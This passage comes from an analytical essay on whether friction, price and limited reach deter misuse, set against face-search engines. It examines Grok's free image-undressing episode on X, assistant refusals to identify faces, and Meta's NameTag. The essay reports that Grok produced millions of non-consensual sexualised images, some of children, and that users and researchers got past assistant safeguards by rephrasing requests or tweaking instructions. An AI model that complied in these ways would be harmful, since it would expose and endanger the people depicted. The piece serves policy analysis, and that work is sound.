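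A larger operation began in December 2022, when police in several countries seized dozens of booter websites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that more than half of them returned under new addresses, typically within a day. The revived sites had the same operators and almost the same names, yet they received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Regaining their reach was much harder than putting the sites back online. Worldwide, attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had very little effect.

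Customers who couldn't find their old booter seem to have found another. PimEyes' owner predicted roughly the same outcome if his site closed, but the loss of visitors shows he was wrong to treat copies as full replacements from the first day. Closing the best-known face search engine might give potential victims some weeks of relief, and perhaps longer if its users had searched only once or twice and had no reason to look for a substitute.

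### Which barrier works on whom

The evidence is strongest for friction as a deterrent to people who are mildly interested and have no habit. Roberts's evidence and the WhatsApp limit both suggest that a little trouble puts off a great many of them. Weibo and local culture can't entirely explain the 65-fold gap between Hong Kong and the mainland, but the gap reflects the price of a VPN and the lack of friends on Twitter as well as friction.

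Limited reach protects people from the same sort of user only if it keeps the tool from being at hand when that user might use it. Telling Beijing students about foreign newspapers had no effect, while the seized booters lost most of their visitors when their familiar web addresses disappeared. Publicity about PimEyes may therefore spread misuse less than a face search button in an app that people open many times a day.

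The evidence for price is the weakest. It is fairly well established that many more people take a small good when it is free than when it has even a low price, but no study isolates the effect of a monthly fee on any kind of misuse. In China, most students went without a VPN although free ones existed, and some who had never bothered with one paid for it after trying it. A fee may still matter a good deal for face search because users have to fill in a form and pay with a card that has their name on it. The form adds friction and the name adds a risk of getting caught, but a service could impose both without charging anything.

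Friction, cost and limited reach do little in the long run to stop people with a strong habit or a lasting motive. About half of Instagram's Chinese users were getting around the firewall within days of the block, and customers of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were back within weeks. A determined abuser would presumably be at least as persistent as an Instagram user.

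## What happened when Grok made image undressing free

At the end of December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave its users a free and very simple way to alter photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Within days, some of them had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of other people. By contrast, about half of the Beijing students who were offered a free way past the firewall never activated it. The Grok change is the closest natural experiment for the worry about face identification, because it moved an abusive use from specialist websites into an assistant that a large public already had. X partly reversed the change within weeks.

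### Undressing tools before Grok

Software that undresses people in photos was already easy to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harm, counted 181 websites offering it in March 2026. According to its report *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month that winter. Users typically got one to five images free, then paid 10 to 50 cents per image or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription.

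Those figures cover the surge on X and the period after it. For the months before, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. ISD's ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, but its list also includes face-swap tools and general image editors without safeguards, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth in traffic.

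People could also ask someone else to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where some users post photographs and others return undressed versions. PimEyes subscribers similarly ran searches on behalf of strangers on the same forum.

Even before Grok, therefore, someone who wanted a single image often didn't have to pay, but they did have to know of a site and upload the photo to it. Most visitors sought these sites out. More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's analysis were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or had saved it. Another quarter came from search engines, and less than 4 percent came from social media.

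### From 29 December to 14 January

Grok has its own account on X, and users can address it in a reply to anyone's post. People were already asking it to put women in bikinis before X introduced one-step image editing on 29 December, and such requests escalated throughout the month, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests peaked on 2 January.

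A 23-year-old student who goes by Maddie posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One man had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second asked for something skimpier. She complained to X and got no response, according to *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Neither man seems to have had any connection with her beyond seeing her post.

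The feature was initially free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X then restricted it to paying subscribers. Accounts date this to either 8 or 9 January because, as Gold reports, the change appears to have come between the Thursday and the Friday. The restriction covered only requests addressed to Grok's account, not the edit button on X or Grok's own app and website.

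On 14 January X announced technical restrictions to stop all users, including subscribers, from getting Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions also had gaps. TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in which testers with free accounts in Britain could still undress real women in images, often just by rephrasing the request.

### Counting the images

Several groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted on X. The hourly figures in the table's first two rows are averages over the period.

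| Estimate by | What it counts | Period | Result | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million | 11,400 |
| *New York Times* | Sexualised images of women | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Hourly rate only | 6,700 |

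The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 percent of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. Because the sample is large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 either way. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which CCDH scaled up to 23,000. That estimate is less certain, and with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

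CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects its estimate far more than sampling error does. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily notes that CCDH didn't say how many images lacked the subject's consent. Some of the images were advertising by adult performers. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* found that performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures made up a sizable part of the visible feed.

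The newspaper was more cautious. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to detect women and another to classify images as sexual. They then checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41 percent of 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women.

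The two estimates are closer than their headline totals. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of CCDH's estimated 3 million images showed women. That is close to the other estimate, the newspaper's 1.8 million, which covers two fewer days.

Conger and colleagues also provide the only before-and-after comparison. In the nine days before Musk's posts, Grok produced 311,762 images of all kinds, and in the next nine it produced 14 times as many. The share of the earlier images that were sexualised is unknown, but even if all of them were, the number of sexualised images rose almost sixfold.

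The number of people responsible is harder to estimate. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the week around New Year and found that 8,500 users had requested them, or about 2.4 images each. If that ratio held for all 3 million images, roughly 1.3 million people requested them. The true number is probably lower, because a partial sample misses some of each person's requests. AI Forensics puts X's audience at over 500 million, so fewer than one user in 400 may have requested the images.

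### Seventy-nine images an hour

In the most quoted comparison, by deepfake researcher Oh, Grok was posting 6,700 images an hour while the "other top five websites for such content averaged 79", Bloomberg reported. Indicator gave 6,700 as a daily figure, but the other estimates are consistent only with the hourly one.

In the sentence about the websites, 79 could be the total for all five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both give it as the total, which makes Grok's output 85 times as large. If it is the average, the total was 395 and Grok's output was 17 times as large.

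On either reading, 79 images an hour looks far too low to be these tools' total output. ISD's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits from December to February, or about 75,000 an hour. Seventy-nine images an hour would be one for every 940 visits, even though the sites offer newcomers free images. Oh's five sites may not be among ISD's ten, and not every visitor to a face-swap site wants to undress somebody. But most likely she could count only images that appeared publicly, and dedicated tools usually deliver theirs in private. If one in 11 visits to ISD's ten sites led to an undressing image, those sites alone would have matched Grok's public output.

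So the comparison shows an enormous difference in publicly visible abuse, but it is poor evidence that Grok made far more images than all the older tools together.

### What the paywall did

On the first day of the paywall, Bouchaud told WIRED that AI Forensics was seeing the same kinds of prompts and results, "just fewer than before" (*X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*). WIRED also found far fewer undressing images in the public feed that Friday, though paying accounts could still make them. Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images.

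AI Forensics reported that verified users, who mostly pay for a subscription, requested 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users kept requesting images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, the volume from Grok's account fell by 78 percent. New subscribers would make the fall smaller.

Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The paywall did not stop those accounts because they had subscribed before it was introduced.

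There are three reasons to doubt that a fee of a few dollars a month caused the whole fall. The craze had already peaked a week earlier. Some users presumably moved to the edit button or the free app, where outsiders couldn't count them. X was also changing the filters. Around half of Grok's images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 to 14 January the share was below 10 percent. A fee reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason why it should change their content so much. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that Grok was by then refusing premium users more often too, or giving them toned-down pictures. The fee might therefore have acted more or less alone for only a few days after 9 January.

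ISD found over 428,000 posts on X between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were from the end of December to 11 January, but there were still more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, even though Grok appears to have stopped complying. Posting a request takes almost no effort, so these counts are weak evidence of how hard anyone would try to get such an image.

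Most of what happened on the free routes is unknown. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate app was still undressing real people after the January restrictions. AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce much more explicit pictures than Grok's account on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes similar material months later. In June, *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026) reported that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, but that includes material depicting no real person.

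Abusers have moved between platforms before. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared the 4chan board with a synthetic control and found that posts rose after Congress passed a law against such images in spring 2025. In a sample of the posts, 86 percent were requests for sexual fakes. Researchers would need daily traffic to the dedicated sites and to Grok's own app around the 9th and the 14th to learn whether abusers also moved in January 2026, but ISD gives only three-month totals.

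### Other explanations for the surge

When image undressing surged at the end of December, the main changes were that it took less effort and more people knew about it. Its being free doesn't explain the timing, because users could already ask Grok for such pictures earlier that month, and dedicated sites gave away a first image.

Musk had a lot to do with the second of these. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to his posts on 31 December, and their low "before" count includes the 29th and 30th, when the editing feature was already live. But new features often take a few days to catch on, so his posts may have sped up something that would have happened anyway. CCDH's total, which starts on the 29th, is about 200,000 higher than the newspaper's, which starts on the 31st. Taken literally, this means that use had jumped before Musk posted. However, the two totals come from separate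 counts, and a 5 percent error in either could account for the difference.

Imitation is at least as important. Grok posted its pictures publicly under the original photo, so everyone reading the thread could see what to type. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) describes how a joke aimed at famous people quickly spread to everyone else. ISD found threads in which the requests grew steadily more vulgar, and concluded that many users wanted to humiliate the woman in front of others. A private tool, even a free one, would have served those users poorly.

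Some established abusers disliked the newcomers. Indicator quotes one member of a Telegram group where people swapped tips, who complained that "too many people using grok under girls post" would ruin it for the rest and that the fakes belonged in private groups. He expected the newcomers to get a working method shut down.

Grok was also unusually permissive. ChatGPT was also free and had a huge audience, but it refused when Bloomberg asked it to put real people in sexualised clothing. Indicator notes that people have got around OpenAI's and Google's safeguards, and since those chats are private, nobody outside the companies knows how often. Still, free access and wide reach evidently aren't enough by themselves to cause a public flood of these images if the assistant refuses most requests.

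Grok probably led people to make undressed images that they would not have made otherwise, even though other undressing apps already existed. PetaPixel also reports that some people defend the trend by pointing to those apps, and Meta and PimEyes' owner have said much the same about face search. Grok would have made little difference if everyone who wanted to use such apps already did. Some of its images surely replaced ones that people would have made elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that the two strangers who altered Maddie's picture would otherwise have saved it and taken it to a specialist website.

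### How far this carries over to face identification

People also have to go to separate websites for face search, where the cost barrier is higher. An undressing site gives new users the finished picture for free, while PimEyes charges for the links that lead to a name. A free assistant that identified faces would therefore remove a larger cost than Grok did by making undressing free.

The saving in effort would be smaller in the common case of identifying a stranger seen in person. On X, the photograph was already on the screen and the user only had to reply to it, but somebody curious about a stranger on a train must first take her picture. Identifying a face from a social media post or dating profile would be about as easy as undressing someone with Grok was.

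The biggest difference between undressing on X and face identification is that the undressing was done for an audience, while a lookup normally happens in private. Nobody else sees the lookup and copies it, and it humiliates no one until the user does something with the name. That removes much of what drove the growth from a few tens of thousands of images a day to nearly half a million. A face identification feature would probably spread more slowly, unless users publicized the results, as the Dvach campaigners did when they exposed women. Neither the 14-fold rise nor Oh's ratio is a sensible forecast for it.

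The users Bouchaud studied made their requests from accounts that anyone could see, and some of those accounts presumably carried real names. People who would be ashamed to publicly ask Grok to undress a colleague might still look up where a stranger works if they could do it privately. The X figures can't show how many such people there are, because they count only people who made requests in public.

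Given these differences, the episode is good evidence that specialist tools can exist for years without meeting all the demand for what they do, which is one part of the case for small barriers. It is weaker evidence that a modest fee holds misuse down. The paywall probably cut the number of public images sharply, but it came after the peak, left free alternatives open and overlapped with new filters.

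The pictures were public, so victims found them, journalists counted them and governments opened investigations, and X restricted the feature 16 days after launching it. If an assistant had spent those 16 days naming strangers in photographs, the people in them would have had nothing to report, and only the company could have counted the lookups, from its own logs.

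## What a free assistant that names faces would change

No large AI company seems to have released an assistant that searches the web for a private person's face, so nobody has observed the effects of one. It would have a huge audience from the first day. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

### What assistants do with a face today

The written rules cover mass surveillance more clearly than the identification of one person in a photo. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, forbid users to build face recognition databases without people's consent or to identify people in public places in real time. They also forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, such as by profiling them. They don't mention naming a stranger in an uploaded picture. Identifying a woman from a photo to find out where she lives would presumably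 break the general privacy rule, but identifying an actor from a frame of a film probably wouldn't.

In practice OpenAI has been stricter than those rules require. In the 2023 tests, which included celebrities and politicians as well as private individuals, its model refused nearly every request to name somebody. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, told developers in October 2025 that Claude would refuse to name people in images. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* says the company's Nova models will also refuse.

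Google has become more permissive since 2023, when its chatbot Bard refused to discuss pictures of people. By July 2025 Gemini, which replaced Bard, readily named Barack Obama from a campaign photograph, as did models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined, but both named him after a small change to their instructions, so they had been able to recognise him from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models several times, and such changes may work less well on the newer ones.

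None of these six models could name a software blogger from the profile picture he had used since 2018, although a Google Images search for his name shows it. GPT-4.1 replied that it didn't know who he was, even with the instructions that had got it to name Obama. This is only one case, but it fits what is known about how these models learn.

### Recognising a celebrity and finding a stranger

A model learns to recognise people from the captioned pictures in its training data. Obama appears in so many that the model learns to associate his features with his name, but most private people appear in too few. OpenAI's 2023 model likewise recognised mainly public figures, and Biometric Update reports that it didn't match faces to pictures on the internet.

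A larger model might recognise more minor actors and local politicians, but to identify most people it would need an index like PimEyes', where a single photo of a person can be enough. So an assistant that names celebrities does little to help someone identify a stranger on a train, and it shouldn't count as evidence that face identification has become free.

Assistants can also name someone in a photo without recognising the face. In an informal trial in 2026 with photos of five public figures, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to identify people by their faces but used web searches and clues in the pictures, such as the conference where one person was speaking. It gave one name in its answer, and two more appeared in the summary of its reasoning that users can read. It failed on the two photos without helpful clues. Five photos of public figures prove little about private people, but a ban on face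 recognition evidently doesn't cover the other clues in a photo that can reveal a name.

Assistants and search engines make different kinds of mistakes. When an Indicator journalist tried to identify the people in a set of deepfake videos in 2025, Google Lens often refused. AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google's search, answered more often and made more mistakes. It mistook the former Univision presenter Jorge Ramos for CNN's Anderson Cooper, though the two don't look alike. PimEyes also returns lookalikes, but it shows their pictures, so users can compare the faces. A chatbot that confidently gives one name leaves users less reason to check, and the person it wrongly names may face the consequences.

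### Meta's NameTag

Meta could build the missing index more easily than most companies, because people have posted photos under their own names on Facebook and Instagram for years. In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported Meta's plans for NameTag, which would let wearers of its camera glasses ask an AI assistant who somebody is. Meta tried to put face recognition into the first version of the glasses in 2021 but gave up because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). An internal memo from May 2025 recommended a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when campaign groups would be busy with other things.

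Meta was still deciding whom NameTag should recognise. MacRumors lists two options: people the wearer already knows through a Meta platform, and people the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a service such as Instagram. Users would not be able to look up just anyone.

A feature limited to contacts would add little risk, since it would mostly remind wearers of names they could find in their own list of friends. A feature that covered public accounts could name a stranger on a train. Many people make their Instagram accounts public so that others can see their pictures, and few of them can have expected this to make their faces searchable. Meta had some warning of how they might react, since it announced a tool for generating AI images of people with public Instagram accounts in the summer of 2026 and shelved it after a backlash.

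On 4 June 2026 *WIRED* reported that it had found code for NameTag in the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) reports that users had downloaded the app more than 50 million times and that Meta had added the main components as early as January. One model detected faces, another cropped them, and a third converted them into numbers to compare with faceprints stored on the phone. The feature was switched off. In a version from May, Meta called it "Connections" and invited users to remember people they had met. Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) notes that the system also stored faces it didn't recognise.

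Face recognition on Meta's smart glasses looks more like a memory aid than a search of every public account. But *WIRED* couldn't establish where the original faceprints would come from, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). Their source determines how many people the glasses could name.

Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after the report. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* quotes an executive who called the feature a pilot effort and said the company hadn't decided what to do, "if anything". In September two families sued, alleging that Meta had used their Facebook and Instagram photos to develop NameTag. Meta called the suit meritless and said it was "not building a universal face database", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos*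 (2026). That statement doesn't rule out an index of everyone with a public Instagram account, or millions of small indexes on people's phones, because neither would be universal.

By December 2026 Meta still hadn't launched the feature. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice president of the European Commission, had warned that some biometric functions in smart glasses could be illegal in the EU. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond had demanded that Meta change the glasses or stop selling them, and an Amsterdam court was due to rule on the demand by 24 December.

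Consumentenbond said that images with recognisable faces reached Meta's servers when wearers asked the assistant a question, although Meta had assured the public it obscured faces first. Meta disputes that it processed any data unlawfully. Two US senators had asked the company in October whether the glasses blur faces, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026). If Consumentenbond is right, outsiders should be wary of relying on a company's description of its safeguards.

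NameTag would reach fewer people through glasses than a chatbot does. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, or about one for every 170 weekly ChatGPT users. The glasses also cost far more than a month of PimEyes, although someone who already owned a pair could identify faces at no extra cost and with almost no effort. An ordinary phone app could spread the feature much faster. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026) mentions that the app for Muse, Meta's new AI agent, overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's chart of free productivity apps.

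Google has taken the opposite approach with its own glasses, which were due in shops on 10 December. Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* explains that the paired phone hides bystanders' faces before an image reaches Gemini, and that Google's rules ban face recognition in apps for the glasses. However, Google's documentation doesn't describe a technical control that would stop an outside app from recognising faces once the user gives it camera access.

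### An invented estimate

The earlier model of misuse treated everyone with a motive as one group. It becomes more useful if it separates opportunists (subscript $o$) from determined abusers (subscript $d$):

$$M = N_o\, r_o\, p_o + N_d\, r_d\, p_d$$

As before, $N$ is the number of people with a motive, $r$ is the share of them who have a tool available, and $p$ is the share of those with a tool who go ahead.

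All the values that follow are invented. Suppose that there are 10 million opportunists, that 5 percent of them know of face search, and that 10 percent of those pay for it. Suppose also that there are 100,000 determined abusers, of whom 50 percent know of it and 80 percent of those pay. Then

$$M_{\text{today}} = 50{,}000 + 40{,}000 = 90{,}000$$

Now a free assistant starts naming faces. Everybody with a motive knows about it, and 50 percent of the opportunists and 95 percent of the determined abusers use it:

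$$M_{\text{free}} = 5{,}000{,}000 + 95{,}000 = 5{,}095{,}000$$

That is about 57 times as many people, almost all of them opportunists. Total harm rises much less if determined abusers do most of it. If each opportunist does one unit of harm and each determined abuser does 100, total harm rises from 4.05 million units to 14.5 million, about 3.6 times as much.

If the assistant blocked 90 percent of the added misuse, 590,500 people would misuse face search, about 6.6 times as many as today. Harm would be about 1.3 times today's level.

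In this example, awareness matters more than the fee. If everybody knew of face search but still had to pay today's price, the number of misusers would rise to 1,080,000, 12 times as many as now. If face search became free but no better known, the number would rise to 297,500, 3.3 times as many as now. The difference comes from a guess, not based on any survey, that only one opportunist in 20 has heard of face search.

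The figure of five million opportunists, or one in 240 of ChatGPT's weekly users, is also a guess, but it can be compared with what happened on X. Fewer than one in 400 X users seem to have asked Grok for sexualised images during the 11-day surge. At that rate, fewer than three million ChatGPT users would misuse a face search. Five million isn't absurd, since it covers a year rather than 11 days, but the comparison is rough because undressing people in public posts differs from looking them up in private.

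### Which assumptions decide the dispute

The table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. Except in the last row, the assistant blocks nothing.

| Assumptions | Misusers today | Misusers with the free assistant | Rise in misusers | Rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90,000 | 5,095,000 | 57 times | 3.6 times |
| Only 5% of opportunists use the assistant | 90,000 | 595,000 | 6.6 times | 2.5 times |
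| One million opportunists instead of 10 million | 45,000 | 595,000 | 13 times | 2.5 times |
| A determined abuser does 10 times an opportunist's harm | 90,000 | 5,095,000 | 57 times | 13 times |
| 95% of determined abusers already use face search | 145,000 | 5,095,000 | 35 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% of determined abusers already use it, and only 5% of opportunists use the assistant | 145,000 | 595,000 | 4.1 times | 1.05 times |
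| Original example with 90% of added misuse blocked | 90,000 | 590,500 | 6.6 times | 1.3 times |

Defenders and skeptics of small barriers mostly argue about opportunists. Yet if only one opportunist in 20 used the assistant, harm would still rise about two and a half times, and even if opportunists did no harm, the total would more than double. This is because another 55,000 determined abusers would use face search. Some of them had never heard of it, and others had but hadn't paid. In the original example, these 55,000 account for more than half of the added harm.

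Skeptics therefore need to show that nearly all determined abusers already use face search or would gain nothing from it. If 95 percent of these abusers use it today, harm rises by half. If, in addition, few opportunists use the assistant, harm rises by only 5 percent, and the skeptics are right for practical purposes.

The available evidence doesn't show how many determined abusers use face search. The New York interviews don't help much because they were about men who already knew who their victims were and where they lived. The most relevant group is abusers whose victims have moved away or were strangers. Investigators who examine convicted stalkers' phones and computers could record whether the stalkers had used a face search engine and how they had heard of it. Even a few hundred such cases would be more useful than better figures on PimEyes' traffic.

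How much harm a determined abuser does relative to an opportunist matters most when there are many opportunists. If a determined abuser does only ten times as much harm, total harm rises 13-fold. Much of the disagreement here is about values, because it depends on how bad it is for a woman to learn that a man who stared at her on a train now knows her name. Two people who agree on every other number will reach different totals if one treats this as a minor annoyance and the other counts the fear it causes.

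The model also assumes that opportunists never become determined abusers. Suppose that one in 100 of those who learn a name develops a lasting motive and goes on to do as much harm as a determined abuser. Harm in the original example then rises about 4.7 times instead of 3.6. The model also counts people rather than searches, so it leaves out the extra searches by a man who would have bought one month of PimEyes but checks a free assistant every week for years.

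### What accounts and logs could reveal

An assistant could in some ways be safer than a specialist site. PimEyes receives a photograph and a payment, while the operator of an assistant with user accounts may also have months of a user's conversations. OpenAI states that it monitors how people use its services and may cut off those who break its rules. Biometric Update reports that ChatGPT already uses account data, such as the account's age and the times of day when its owner is active, to estimate whether a user is an adult.

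A company that can do this could also notice when a man uploads a picture of his former partner after an evening of angry messages about her. Without having to judge motives, it could also limit each account to a few lookups a month, which would stop people from running searches for a whole forum, as PimEyes subscribers did on 4chan.

Identity checks are also feasible. ChatGPT users who dispute the estimate of their age can prove their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona. A similar check could compare the user's face with the one in the uploaded photo and let people search only for themselves. This would still help people find images of themselves and would make the feature useless to stalkers, but it would also prevent people from checking on a suitor.

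These safeguards work only if the company can see what its users do, and companies are under pressure to see less. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that it automatically deletes uploaded images after Claude processes them. Google says it does the same with images that its glasses send to Gemini. According to the Los Angeles Times, Mark Zuckerberg promised in September 2026 that nobody, not even Meta, would be able to access people's data from certain AI features of its glasses.

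Such promises protect honest users, who don't want a company to keep pictures of their families. They also protect stalkers, because Meta couldn't suspend a stalker or answer a police request if it couldn't see whom he had looked up. A system that matches faces on the phone, as the NameTag code did, might leave the company with no record. It could therefore protect against misuse less well than PimEyes, which at least has its customers' payment details.

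A company also has to act on what it sees. xAI said it would suspend people who used its chatbot, Grok, to undress others in images, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) says that little had happened by January. Those requests were public and their purpose was obvious. A suspended user can also open another free account or pay for a specialist engine.

### Whether a lookup shows its purpose

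A request to identify a face is usually ambiguous, unlike a request to undress somebody in a photo. An old school friend and a violent former partner can upload the same picture and ask the same question. The assistant could ask why they want to know, but the former partner would probably lie.

People who gain from abuse soon learn how to avoid detection. In November 2026 Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a letter to Zuckerberg about advertisements for undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had acknowledged in 2025 that the advertisers escaped detection by using harmless-sounding text, new web addresses and networks of related accounts. It announced new detection measures, yet researchers later linked 444 connected apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026. Outsiders could eventually find these advertisements because they had to be shown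 to the public, but someone who disguises a single private lookup doesn't take that risk.

Even a good detector would have trouble picking out the most dangerous users, because there are so few of them. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that 100 million innocent users and 95,000 determined abusers look up faces each year. If a detector catches 90 percent of the abusers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent users, it flags 85,500 abusers and five million innocent users, so only about one flagged user in 60 is an abuser. That many false flags may be acceptable if the assistant only refuses to answer the people flagged, but not if the company reports them to the police or closes their accounts.

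Detection probably also works better on opportunists, who act on impulse and have less reason to plan a cover story. The estimate above is based on the assistant blocking 90 percent of the added misuse in both groups. If it blocked 90 percent of the added opportunists but none of the added determined abusers, harm would rise about 2.5 times instead of 1.3 times. A company could then truthfully report that it had stopped nearly nine in ten of the new misusers, even though most of the new harm still occurred.

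The company could avoid guessing at motives by telling people when somebody looks them up. A stalker would then risk alerting his victim, which would deter him more than a log that nobody reads. But the company could notify only people whose faces and contact details it already had. A notice could also endanger a woman who was checking whether a man she met online was violent.

An assistant might therefore be safer per search than PimEyes and still increase total harm. In the original example, it would have to block 72 percent of attempted misuse in both groups to keep harm at today's level. Everyone it blocked would also have to give up instead of going back to a specialist engine. A blanket refusal can easily reach that rate, as OpenAI's model did in 2023, but an assistant that answers honest requests would have to reach it by judging each user's intent.
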